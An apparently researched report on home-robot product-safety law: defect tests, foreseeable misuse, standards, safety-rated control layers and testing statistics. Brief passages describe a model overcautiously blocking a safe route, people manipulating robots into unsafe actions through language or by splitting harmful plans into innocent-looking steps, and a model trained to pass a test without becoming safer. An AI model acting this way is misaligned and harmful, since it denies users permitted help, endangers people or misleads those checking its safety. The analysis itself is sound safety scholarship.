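To avoid the accident, the robot has to recognise that the cord connects the two objects and predict what will happen when it pulls. If it can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another angle or ask the owner.

The lamp is a thought experiment, and the Berkeley researchers ran no experiments of their own, but they cite 30 trials that support their argument. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) sent a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot through a laboratory on six tasks, five times each. The planned route was safe in three of the tasks. In the other three, it broke a rule that depends on context, such as one signalled by a row of traffic cones. With obstacle avoidance alone, the robot completed all 15 safe runs but avoided the danger in none of the 15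 unsafe ones.

The researchers then repeated the trials with their own system, CORE. A vision-language model infers safety rules from the camera images, the system marks the forbidden areas on a map, and a controller keeps the robot out of them. CORE handled 26 of the 30 runs correctly, and the controller enforced every boundary it was given. In one of the four failures, the model was too cautious and blocked a safe route. The other three came from misidentified objects or misplaced boundaries.

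Thirty trials is a small sample, and the researchers chose the unsafe tasks because obstacle avoidance could not solve them. Spot also only walked and did not handle objects. Still, all the errors came from identifying what was dangerous and where, while the part that resembles a safety-rated control layer worked every time.

Stopping can cause an injury too. In another experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. A safety layer that stops the arm as soon as it touches a child could therefore cause the scald it is supposed to prevent.

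### Three readings of "defect"

A regulator could call a model defective because it causes harm more often than a benchmark. Suppose the fleet's old version caused one contact per million robot-hours and the new version causes ten times as many, raising the fleet's total from about one a month to about nine. Complaints would soon reveal that difference. The rate of rarer harms, such as scalds, is much harder to estimate from fleet data.

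Comparing injury rates fits the EU's definition of risk well, and it works even when no part is faulty. But home robots have no agreed benchmark, and it matters a lot whether the comparison is with the previous version, competing robots or a person doing the same chores. An overall rate can also hide a change in who gets hurt. If the update also halved the number of dropped pans, total injuries might fall while scalds to children rose, and the company could call the new version safer.

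Under another reading, a model is defective if a safer one was available. This test suits the fleet unusually well because the company already has a safer alternative in last month's version, which did the same job a few seconds more slowly. Many American courts expect plaintiffs alleging a design defect to show a reasonable alternative design. The CPSC considers product liability decisions, and its rule lists alternative designs among the things a company should examine when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable and reportable.

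EU law is more cautious. Under Article 6 of the General Product Safety Regulation, a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one exists or because its maker could have made it safer. A regulator could still use last month's version as evidence that the new version's risk is not the minimum compatible with fetching drinks. The company would reply that this is an indirect way of making the argument Article 6 rules out. The regulator probably has the better case, because it would also rely on actual contacts and a burn, but the question is unsettled.

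A strict safer-alternative reading would make almost every model defective within months. Fan and colleagues retrained π0.5 on 607 pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe in each pair. The share of runs that broke no limit rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training attempts, and the best attempt reached 94.5%. It would be odd to call the original model and the two weaker attempts defective once the best one existed. The reading is more convincing when the alternative is cheap and the company knew about it. Chang and colleagues reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4% just by reminding their models that the people and animals in the images were living beings. A company that knew of such a fix and left it out would struggle to defend its robot.

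Third, testers could look for a specific behaviour that they can reproduce. For the fleet, they would put a child-sized dummy on a chair near a table, give the robot a cup of water to deliver, and run the scene 100 times with each version. The robot need not make exactly the same movement each time. If the new version reaches past the dummy's shoulder in 70 runs and the old one in two, the testers have found the behaviour and the conditions that produce it. The trials on real robot arms in *RedVLA* suggest that some failures of learned models are repeatable enough for this.

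Treating reproducible behaviour as the defect fits the American test best, because the CPSC already asks under what conditions a defect appears. It also gives the company something definite to fix. But it misses robots that fail rarely and in a different way each time. A company could also train the model to pass the dummy test without making it more careful around people in general.

Testers can partly avoid both problems by varying the scene. For the lamp, Tsai and colleagues propose changing only whether the cord can pull the pitcher, while keeping the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same. Repeating this with other cords, cloths and handles would test whether the robot notices connected objects at all.

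All three readings lead to the same answer for the example fleet. In the United States, the strongest case would use the reproducible behaviour to establish the defect and the rate of harm to show that the risk is substantial. The previous version would be evidence that the company could have avoided it. In the EU, the rate and severity of harm would matter most, and the dummy test would be supporting evidence.

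### If every robot fails sometimes

A company could object that these readings would make every home robot defective from its first day, because every learned model fails at some rate, a safer one is usually in development, and patient testers will find some scene in which it repeatedly fails. "Defective" would then no longer distinguish bad robots from good ones. Regulators would have to recall even robots that do far more good than harm, such as those that help people who can't carry a cup themselves.

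The usual reply is to balance risk against usefulness. The Consumer Product Safety Commission considers a knife acceptable because its usefulness is "made possible by the same aspect which presents the risk of injury". Likewise, a robot strong enough to lift a full laundry basket is strong enough to hurt someone. The shortcut past the child's shoulder is different because the robot would be almost as useful without it. If the shortcut saves three seconds on each of five deliveries a day, every household gains 15 seconds a day, and about two people a year get scalded.

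The company would prefer to weigh those scalds against everything the robot does. The CPSC's factors include the utility of the product as a whole, which gives this argument some support. But the knife example favours the narrower comparison, because under the broader one a sufficiently useful robot could have any number of needless dangers without being defective.

It may be hard, though, to remove one behaviour from a learned model without affecting others. The retraining that made π0.5 safer also lowered its success rate from 99.5% to 98.7%. A company might find that it can't remove the shortcut without making the robot clumsier at something else. The CPSC would then also have to weigh the scalds against that loss, mostly using the company's own data.

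Balancing also means accepting some injuries. Suppose a robot drops a hot drink once in a million deliveries, for a different reason each time, and no available model does better. An owner with a tremor might spill far more often. The robot is probably not defective under the American test, and under the European test its risk may well be the minimum compatible with carrying drinks. But both tests depend on who is exposed. The same drop rate could be acceptable for an adult living alone and too high in a home with toddlers, even though both robots run identical weights.

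## Foreseeable misuse of a robot that follows spoken instructions

The robot in the example fleet burned a child while doing what its maker had sold it to do, but owners will also ask robots to do things their makers never intended. Someone will tell a robot to hold the baby, and a six-year-old will tell one to fetch the scissors. Product safety law requires companies to address reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use they did not intend but should expect from ordinary human behaviour. A company therefore can't escape the law just by showing that a customer used its product wrongly.

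### How the rules word it

The main texts express this idea differently. ISO 12100, the last in the table, is the international standard for assessing the risks of machines.

| Text | Wording | What it compares the use with |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC rule on defects | "the role of consumer misuse of the product and the foreseeability of such misuse" | Nothing specified |
| General Product Safety Regulation | "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use" | Nothing, because misuse is not a separate category |
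| Machinery Regulation | Unintended use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour" | The instructions for use |
| AI Act, Article 3 | Use that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems | The intended purpose, including what the advertising promises |
| ISO 12100 | Unintended use that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour" | The designer's intention |

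The CPSC proposed adding misuse to the factors it considers when deciding whether a product is defective, according to a 2006 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Sues Leachco After Infant Lounger Company Refuses to Recall Products* (2022) notes that the agency's hazard-reporting rules do not generally define "foreseeable".

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation requires a product to be safe in any use the company could reasonably foresee, even if the manual forbids it. Article 6 also covers products whose appearance is likely to lead people to use them in ways the designers did not plan, and products that children are likely to use even though they were not made for children. A robot with a head, two hands and a friendly voice arguably looks able to look after a toddler, so people might use it for childcare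 even if it was not designed for that.

The AI Act counts advertised uses as part of a product's intended purpose, so a maker whose video shows a robot playing with children could hardly call that misuse. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse covers interactions with other machines, such as a robot treating television dialogue as an instruction. But a home robot probably falls outside both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk class, so the broader wording of the General Product Safety Regulation matters most. Tsai and colleagues describe ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, in similarly broad terms, as covering hazards under intended or reasonably foreseeable use.

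American courts started from a narrower position. According to In Compliance Magazine, the California Supreme Court limited a manufacturer's liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) to products "unsafe for its intended use". The CPSC has since gone much further in its own enforcement. Its leading case concerned Zen Magnets, small, powerful magnetic balls that people build into sculptures and that children sometimes swallow. A judge found that the magnets had no defect because proper use posed no danger. The commissioners overturned that finding by three votes to one, holding in the CPSC's *Final Decision and Order* (2017) that a product can be defective "based solely on reasonably foreseeable misuse". They reasoned that the agency could otherwise do little about furniture that falls on children who climb it.

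Buerkle (2017), in *Opinion of Acting Chairman Buerkle Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part*, objected that the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule does not implicitly define "use" to include misuse. Zen Magnets challenged the recall order in court, and a federal appeals court rejected its claim that the process was unfair (Simpson, 2020, *10th Circ. Backs CPSC's Zen Magnet Recall Decision*).

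The order also describes how the CPSC finds a defect, starting with whether a characteristic of the product creates a risk of injury. If the product can work without that characteristic, the agency may find a defect without further analysis. If the product needs it, or if the finding would take the product off the market, the agency weighs the risk against the product's usefulness. When applying this method to a robot, it is useful to ask which instructions the robot needs to obey to do its job.

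### A treadmill and a baby lounger

Peloton's Tread+ home treadmill could pull a child under its rear roller. Peloton told owners that it was not for anyone under 16 and that they should keep children, pets and objects away from it at all times, but children got near it anyway. On 17 April 2021 the CPSC urged families with small children to stop using it, citing 39 incidents, one of them fatal. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said that the treadmill met the applicable safety standards, in a reply included in the CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021). Less than three weeks after the warning, the company and the agency announced a recall of about 125,000 machines.

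Owners could return the treadmill for a refund, or keep it and have Peloton move it to a room children could not enter. Peloton also planned a software update that would lock the machine after each use and require a four-digit passcode. But the CPSC believed at least one incident had happened while a parent was running on the treadmill, when a lock would not help. Two years later, the CPSC approved a physical guard that cuts the power when it touches a person or object. According to the CPSC's *Peloton Tread+ Rear Guard Repair Approved* (2023), Peloton had by then received 351 reports of people, pets or objects going under the machine, 279 of them after the recall.

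Some of those 279 may concern earlier incidents. The recall notice listed 72 reports besides the child's death, but according to the CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023), there were more than 150 before Peloton first told the agency about the hazard. The penalty settled charges that the company had reported too late. The CPSC also alleged, according to Arnold & Porter (2023), that Peloton had moved a warning label to the rear of the treadmill and evaluated a design change years before reporting. If so, the company knew that people were getting hurt despite its instructions. Because Peloton settled, no judge decided whether foreseeable misuse made the treadmill defective.

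From 2009, Leachco, a small family company in Oklahoma, sold about 180,000 Podsters, padded loungers for babies who are awake. It warned carers not to let a baby sleep in one, to supervise at all times and to use it only on the floor. The CPSC linked the Podster to the deaths of three babies whom adults had placed on it to sleep, two in daycare and one in bed between her parents. In 2022 the agency's staff sought an order requiring Leachco to notify customers and refund them, and Leachco fought the case.

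Young (2024), the judge hearing the case, accepted in *Memorandum Opinion and Initial Order Denying Relief Sought in the Complaint* that the misuse was foreseeable, since Leachco's own designer knew that her granddaughter had slept on a Podster. But he found no defect. He held that the design must contribute to the misuse in a way that a different product would not, and the agency's experts had not identified a safer lounger for comparison. One expert had testified that no warning would reduce the danger, which made it hard to fault Leachco's warnings. Young also noted that there had been at most three deaths in more than 12 years, and no reported injury to a baby when carers used the Podster as intended.

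The agency's staff appealed, but the commissioners never ruled on the merits. The CPSC's *Order Vacating Initial Decision, Dismissing Complaint and Returning Case to Adjudication* (2026) cancelled Young's decision and ended the case. The commissioners said that a mandatory standard for infant cushions had taken effect in May 2025 and that the agency could spend its money better elsewhere. Young's opinion is therefore not a precedent, but the Zen Magnets decision still stands. It was still reasonable for Young to require a link between design and misuse, and a robot company would surely argue for the same requirement.

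A robot company would find it harder to win with that argument. A cushion cannot detect that a baby has fallen asleep on it, whereas misuse of a robot often starts with a spoken request that the robot receives and then carries out.

### Five kinds of misuse

Suppose a mug of tea and a toy are on the kitchen counter, and the owner says "take that over to Sam", who is two. If the robot takes the tea, it is a stretch to call the command misuse, because people talk like that all day. CLM includes "the owner who gave an ambiguous verbal command" among the people a court might hold liable. But a company that sells a robot controlled by ordinary speech has to expect ambiguous commands, and a line in the manual about speaking precisely would do almost nothing. The design has to deal with the ambiguity. The robot could take the toy or ask what the owner means. To avoid asking too often, it could ask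 only when one of the plausible readings is dangerous.

A child who gives the robot orders is also behaving normally. In the Zen Magnets case, the CPSC relied on evidence that it is normal for small children to put magnets in their mouths, and ordering a robot around is surely normal for a six-year-old. CLM suggests warning buyers that a robot may not reliably distinguish a child from an adult. Parents should know this, but they can't supervise the robot all day. A better design would let unfamiliar voices request only harmless tasks and require a known adult to approve anything involving heat, blades or medicines. If the robot can't reliably identify the speaker, it should treat the speaker as a child.

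Peloton's passcode controlled who could start the treadmill but did not keep other people from standing behind it. Voice recognition has a similar limit, since a robot that identifies every speaker correctly could still burn a child while following a parent's instructions.

The hardest case is leaving the robot to watch a toddler or a frail parent. The robot might hurt the person, or it might fail to help when the toddler chokes. A warning can help, because an adult decides whether to leave and can understand why it is unsafe. But the robot also has to refuse the job. If a daughter says "keep an eye on Dad while I'm out" and the robot answers "of course", its design encourages the misuse. Young found that link missing in the Podster case. A refusal would also reach her just as she is about to leave, when a warning is most useful. Similarly, the recall of Onewheel electric boards included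 a software update that alerts riders as they approach the board's limits.

Refusing to watch over someone can leave that person worse off, since a robot that phones a daughter when her father falls is better than nothing. The maker could offer fall alerts as a tested function, but they would then be an intended use and would have to work reliably. Some owners will leave without telling the robot, and the maker then has to rely on its warnings and on how carefully the robot behaves around vulnerable people. The maker could also program the robot to stop risky chores when the only person in view is a small child.

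If someone tells a home robot to hit a family member and it obeys, the CPSC could treat its obedience as a defect under the method in the Zen Magnets order, because the robot doesn't need to follow such an instruction to fetch tea or fold laundry. Unlike a knife, a robot can be designed to refuse, which weakens any comparison the company might draw with a knife maker, who is not usually responsible for a stabbing. The robot has to refuse because a warning won't stop someone who wants to cause harm.

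That is still difficult, as tests by Chang and colleagues showed. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, reports that people can manipulate robots into unsafe actions through language. A person can also break a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent. No company could block every attempt, and a regulator would probably focus on whether the robot refused obvious requests and whether the company fixed the failures it knew about.

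A robot's refusal must also be safe. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that abandons a request while carrying a full container. It must steady the container or put it down before doing anything else.

Article 6 of the General Product Safety Regulation covers the last case, an outsider taking control, even though it isn't misuse by the owner. Where the nature of the product requires it, the safety assessment must consider protection against "malicious third parties" and the possible loss of the product's connection. The CPSC's list of factors does not mention hackers, but it ends with a catch-all for any "other factors relevant to the determination".

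Advising users to choose a strong password helps a little, but most of the protection has to come from the design. If the robot allows teleoperation, the maker has to secure that channel. The safety-rated control layer should also apply the same limits to every command, whatever its source, and nobody should be able to switch those limits off remotely. Tsai and colleagues assume that a faulty component can't bypass the robot's safety mechanism, but the maker would have to prove that this holds against a capable attacker.

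### A robot for everything

Most of these definitions compare what people do with a product to its intended use. Makers of home robots advertise general help around the house and promise more abilities later. If the intended use is whatever the owner asks for, no request can be misuse, and the company must make the robot safe for almost all requests. The alternative is to declare a limited set of tasks and treat everything else as misuse.

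CLM predicts that the first serious lawsuit over a home robot will resemble the early Tesla Autopilot cases, and rightly predicts that the maker will argue that the user misused the product or failed to supervise it. That argument will be hard to make for a company that advertised a robot for every chore and promised that owners would not have to supervise the work.

The company does not have to foresee everything an owner might ask for, because there are far fewer ways to injure someone than there are chores. A robot that keeps hot liquids away from people will do so whether it is carrying tea, soup or something the company never thought of. The company can therefore test for burns, cuts, crushing, falls and poisoning instead of trying to list every request. These tests can miss some hazards, such as a lamp cord caught around a pitcher. The company has some protection in the strangest of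 those cases because the standard covers only misuse that is "reasonably" foreseeable.

Stating limits on a robot's use can further narrow the problem of foreseeable misuse, if the company's advertising is consistent with those limits. It helped Leachco that it had never advertised the Podster for sleep. In the Zen Magnets case, the evidence included a promotional video called "Never Let Go of Childhood Wonder". If a robot company writes "do not use near children" in its manual but shows a family in its advertisement, the warning is unlikely to help the company much.

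The company also has to enforce the limits where it can. A line of text could not make Peloton's treadmill belt recognise a toddler, and the eventual remedy was a piece of hardware. A robot can often enforce a limit by declining a request. Because refusals are easy to build in, a limit that exists only in the manual will look like an attempt to shift the blame. The CPSC could argue that a robot that refuses the request is an obvious safer design, while a European authority would have to show that the foreseeable use itself was too dangerous.

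Limits that are too strict create a different problem, because owners work around them. In *Southland Mower* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the CPSC's authority extended to injuries to people who remove the protective shields from their lawnmowers. Young explains that people were inclined to disable the guard if it interfered with the mower's performance. Owners of a robot that refuses to carry hot drinks will soon learn to tell it that the tea is cold, and the company should expect this too. It might do better with a rule that people will accept, such as carrying hot drinks only in cups with lids. A lid would probably have prevented most of the burn to the child in the example fleet.

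### Counting misuse

Nobody in the Leachco case knew how often parents let babies sleep on the Podster, though the agency's expert had found reviews and social media posts that described it. A robot company may be able to count instances of misuse in its conversation logs. If one in 50 homes in the example fleet asked its robot to watch a child once a week, the logs would contain 200 such requests a week, or more than 10,000 a year. After the first month, the company could no longer claim that the request was unforeseeable.

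The company's duty would then grow as it learned more about how people misuse the robot. The European Commission's guidelines expect companies to "foresee, as far as possible, what dangers a product can pose", and logs allow a company to foresee more of them. Peloton's penalty shows how damaging a file of unreported incidents can be to a company in the United States. A robot company would have less excuse for delay, because it can update every robot to refuse a dangerous instruction.

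Logs can also help the company by providing good evidence that a request is rare. If nobody in the 10,000 homes makes a certain request in a month, the true rate is at most about three homes in 10,000 a month, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the homes are independent and that the company's software recognises the request when it occurs. Rarity is a weak defence, however, if the possible injury is severe.

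However, logs record only what people say to the robot. They miss the parent who leaves a toddler with it without saying anything, so babysitting may be common even if few people ask the robot to do it. The company could combine the logs with camera data, but this would raise far greater privacy problems.

Proving that misuse is common doesn't prove a defect. Young accepted that sleeping on the Podster was "not uncommon" but still ruled for Leachco because he saw no link between that misuse and the design. Conversation logs could show such a link, since they contain the robot's replies as well as the owner's requests. If the robot agreed to babysit 200 times a week, the company would struggle to argue that its design didn't contribute to the misuse.

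This gives companies a reason not to collect data on how people misuse their robots. A maker could process speech on the robot, delete it at once, and truthfully say that this protects its customers' privacy. But it could still have each robot report how often it received certain kinds of dangerous request, without sending the conversations. If a company chose not to collect even those totals, a regulator could fairly ask how it had tried to foresee misuse.

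## Safety standards and tests before sale

A company that has listed the foreseeable uses of its robot still has to decide how hard an arm may push and how much testing is enough. Product safety laws mostly leave such details to technical standards, which set requirements and test methods for a type of product. Committees of engineers, many of them from industry, write these standards.

### What a standard does in law

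In the United States, most product standards are voluntary. The Consumer Product Safety Act tells the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a mandatory one if the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to follow it. Otherwise, the agency can write its own standard, but it must first find that the risk is unreasonable and that the benefits of the rule bear a reasonable relationship to its costs. That is hard to do for a product that almost nobody owns, because there are no injuries to count. (The infant cushions in the Leachco case got a mandatory standard because Congress had ordered the CPSC to write rules for nursery products.)

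No mandatory US standard applies to a home robot as a whole. A few rules cover parts of it. For example, the rule requiring child-resistant compartments for button batteries could apply to a remote control. A robot sold as a children's toy would have to meet the mandatory toy standard.

CPSC staff wrote in 2021 that they were addressing the hazards of AI by helping to develop voluntary standards, and they listed eight efforts to build on. Two, UL 3300 and UL 4600, are directly relevant here. Another concerns the encoding of text characters, and staff probably listed it by mistake instead of the work of an international committee on AI.

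A company that meets a voluntary standard can still face a recall. Peloton said its treadmill met the applicable standards, but the CPSC still sought a recall. In most American courts, compliance is evidence that a design was reasonable, but not conclusive proof.

Standards have more legal force in the EU. If the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities must presume that a product that meets it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). They can still act if they have evidence that the product is dangerous. According to ELE Times, the latest standard for industrial robots is awaiting listing.

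The presumption applies only to the law under which the Commission listed the standard. The catalogue entry for the draft European edition of ISO 13482, the standard that fits home robots best, links it to machinery law. If a home robot is a household appliance, and so outside the Machinery Regulation, meeting that standard would create no presumption under the radio rules. The company could still use compliance with the standard as evidence of safety under the General Product Safety Regulation.

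China seems to be moving towards mandatory rules. In August its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December, Xinhua reported that the ministry was seeking comments on plans for nine mandatory national standards, including ones for mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design. The ethical design standard would require users to confirm intimate physical contact and would ban robots from encouraging emotional dependence. These are only plans to write standards, and the comment period lasts a week, but the CPSC has nothing comparable under way for home robots.

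### The main standards

ISO 13482:2014, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers personal-care robots, including "mobile servant robots" that fetch and carry things. It requires the maker to assess and reduce many hazards, including battery faults, tipping over, collisions and incorrect autonomous decisions. It also sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as speed limits and emergency stops. For autonomous decisions, however, it only requires in general terms that the risk be acceptable, and it has no test for whether a learned model will, for example, carry a hot drink past a child.

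ISO registered the final draft of its new safety standard for service robots for formal approval in July 2025, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. Ingold's statement in March that ISO had updated the standard in 2025 was therefore incorrect. The new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, and it adds material on physical contact with people and on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2024), an earlier draft set no requirements for robots that carry people, so the maker of a robot that lifts someone out of a chair would need to find requirements elsewhere.

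UL 3300, from the American standards organisation UL, covers service, education and entertainment robots, including those for consumers. It was an outline when the CPSC staff listed it, and UL published it as a full standard in 2024. It addresses electric shock, fire and battery hazards, and the dangers of a robot moving among untrained people. A laboratory can check, for instance, whether the robot tips over or fails to detect a person in its path. As with ISO 13482, the tests focus on the machine and its safety functions and do little to assess whether the model chooses sensible actions.

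ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, which includes most humanoids. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The standard was still a committee draft in June 2026.

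ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* also won't apply to homes. It covers only workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, and refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. The most detailed rules on falling humanoids will therefore protect trained workers but not young children at home. A home robot maker could follow them voluntarily, but would have to work out how to adapt them to cases such as a robot falling on someone asleep on the floor. The draft also excludes dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. A home robot carrying hot tea poses a milder version of the same problem.

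UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), requires the maker of an autonomous product to write a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. An independent assessor then checks the safety case for gaps. UL wrote the standard mainly for self-driving vehicles, and it doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe particular road tests.

A safety case suits a foundation model better than a fixed list of tests, because the maker has to explain why its tests represent real homes and what would show that the argument was wrong. For the example fleet, a good assessor would have asked what the model might do to deliver drinks faster. The weakness is that the maker writes the argument. If the maker never thinks of the shortcut past people's shoulders, its safety case can look complete without it, and the assessor may not think of it either.

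Researchers and standards committees are both slow to fill these gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, fewer dealt with standards, and key standards lagged behind the technology. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The example fleet would go through more than 90 versions of its movement model in that time.

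### A simple layer under an untrusted model

Since nobody can test a large model in every situation, engineers usually treat it as untrusted and rely on a safety-rated control layer beneath it to check each command against fixed limits. The layer uses its own sensors where possible, so that a mistake by the model doesn't also stop the layer from detecting hazards. Makers can buy some of these parts ready-made. In June, *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reported on a newly certified sensor that detects obstacles by sound and is aimed mainly at industrial robots.

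"Safety-rated" refers to a measurable level of reliability. A common target for robots is performance level d under ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems. A function at this level must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate this rate from the failure rates of the parts, the number of backup channels and how quickly the system detects its own faults. They can't do this for a movement model, because its mistakes don't come from parts wearing out.

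The layer also has to be fast. Li and colleagues warn that a safety check can reach the right decision too late to matter. If a second large model took half a second to review each movement, an arm moving at one metre a second would travel 50 centimetres before the review finished. Simply comparing numbers takes a few milliseconds.

| Hazard | What the layer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits someone | Cap its speed | A slower blow |
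| The arm presses someone against a wall | Stop or retreat at a force limit | Pressure up to that limit |
| A joint pinches a finger | Stop when the joint meets resistance | A brief pinch, which covers over the joint could prevent |
| The robot falls after losing power | Very little | Much of the robot's weight landing on someone |
| The robot spills a hot drink | Limit speed, and tilt if designed to | A gentle touch that still causes a scald |
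| The robot brings the wrong medicine | Nothing | Poisoning |
| The robot leaves a stove on | Nothing | A fire after the robot has left the kitchen |

Even the limits in the first rows depend on who the robot might touch. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people, suggests a maximum of 65 newtons for a sustained press against an adult worker's face. Home robots need lower limits for children, but a limit low enough for a baby may leave the robot too weak to open a heavy door.

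A factory robot arm usually has brakes that hold it in place when someone presses the emergency stop and cuts the power, but a standing humanoid falls if it loses power. If the centre of mass of a 30-kilogram robot drops by 70 centimetres, the fall releases about 200 joules. An arm with two kilograms of moving mass has one joule of energy at one metre a second. NEO's low weight reduces the energy of a fall, but the fall would still be far more violent than a blow from such an arm.

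The robot could crouch before cutting its own power. But crouching takes time and depends on the motors, battery and balance software working, so the maker has to make at least part of that system safety-rated too. A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids most of the problem, but it can't climb stairs. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, an article on Automation.com, says that until suitable standards exist, the companies using two-legged robots bear the risk of injuries from falls. In a home, the family would bear that risk.

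The hazards in the last three rows of the table are harder to deal with because the danger lies in what the robot is handling or has left behind. Simple measures can still reduce some of that danger. A temperature sensor in the palm could trigger a rule that keeps hot objects a metre from people, if the robot can detect people reliably. The maker could stop the robot from handling medicines altogether, and a stove can switch itself off without the robot's help. But each of these measures deals with one known hazard, and none would help with the lamp cord caught around a pitcher.

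Erikk Cass of iMerit argues in Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has gone wrong earlier in its decision-making. He wants companies to show that their robots learn from every failure. iMerit sells data services for training AI, so it has a commercial interest in that recommendation. Still, the stove and medicine examples support the view that the model itself has to become safer. Until it does, the layer makes some of its mistakes less harmful.

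### When an outside body has to check

If the EU's Machinery Regulation covers a home robot, and the learned model that detects people and stops the arm counts as "self-evolving", the maker must involve a notified body in certifying that model, even if the maker follows every harmonised standard.

The maker can have the notified body examine a representative robot and its technical documents, or have it approve and supervise the maker's whole quality system. The maker can also have each robot checked individually, but this is impractical for 10,000 robots. Under the Regulation, the learned system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, it must record data on safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

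The term "defined task" is easy to apply to a machine that stacks boxes. To apply it to a robot sold to help around the house, the maker would have to list the robot's tasks or forbidden actions, which would be useful in itself.

The child in the fleet example would still get burned even if a notified body confirmed that the detector stops the arm before a hard collision, because the assessment would not cover the movement model.

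### The Figure lawsuit

American law doesn't require an outside assessment of a home robot, so the public depends heavily on the company's own testers. In the best-known dispute about such work, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025.

Gruendel held the post from March to September 2025, according to DigiconAsia. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He also alleges that the company "gutted" a safety plan (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, 2025). He says that in tests the Figure 02 produced more than enough force to fracture a skull.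 The Figure 02 is an earlier model than the one Figure intends for homes.

Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for "poor performance", as quoted in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a post on Mike Kalil's blog. There is no public report of a ruling or settlement.

A verdict might not reveal much about the robot, because Gruendel's claims are for retaliation and wrongful termination under California law. According to the law firm DDG, one of the statutes presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. The court would mainly have to decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel. He could win even if the robot were safe, provided his concerns were reasonable.

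A high force measurement does not prove that a robot is defective, because heavy housework takes strength. The robot's safety depends on whether a safety-rated control layer reliably prevents it from using that strength against a person. An outside assessor would ask for both the force measurements and evidence that the control layer is reliable.

### How many hours are enough?

The obvious way to show that a robot is safe is to run it for a long time and see whether it hurts anyone. Suppose serious injuries occur at random at a constant rate of λ per robot-hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

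P(no injuries) = e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n hours of testing without an injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is about 3/n per hour. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in the test.

A company that wants to show its robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million robot-hours must test it for three million robot-hours without a serious injury. Fifty test robots running 20 hours a day produce 1,000 hours a day, so the test takes 3,000 days, or about eight years. If one serious injury occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 13 years.

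A target of one serious injury per million robot-hours is not especially strict. The example fleet runs for about 11 million robot-hours a year, so at that rate it would seriously injure about 11 people annually.

A thousand robots could finish the test in 150 days, but the fleet's movement model changes every month. Even all 10,000 robots sold run each version for a combined total of only 900,000 hours, which with no injuries gives an upper bound of 3.3 injuries per million hours. The company could combine hours from several versions, but only by assuming that the updates between them did not affect safety, which would have been wrong for the example fleet.

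The test hours also have to resemble real use. Testing fifty robots in a laboratory without children doesn't show how they behave around children. Koetsier similarly complains that polished demonstrations show what a robot can do in good conditions, but not how it handles the rare, messy situations that matter most for safety. Real trials are also often too few. If nobody was injured in Figure's 420 household trials, that would rule out only injury rates above about one in 140 trials.

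Simulators can produce millions of hours of testing cheaply, but the resulting bound on the rate of harm applies only to the simulated conditions. A simulator that leaves out people or heat can't be used to estimate how often a robot would scald someone.

A better use of the same 50 robots is to test dangerous scenes directly, such as the delivery past a child-sized dummy. At one delivery a minute each, they complete 60,000 runs a day. If they complete 30,000 runs without a contact, which takes half a day, that is enough to show that the contact rate in that scene is below one in 10,000. The fleet's faulty version, which often takes the shortcut, would have failed within minutes.

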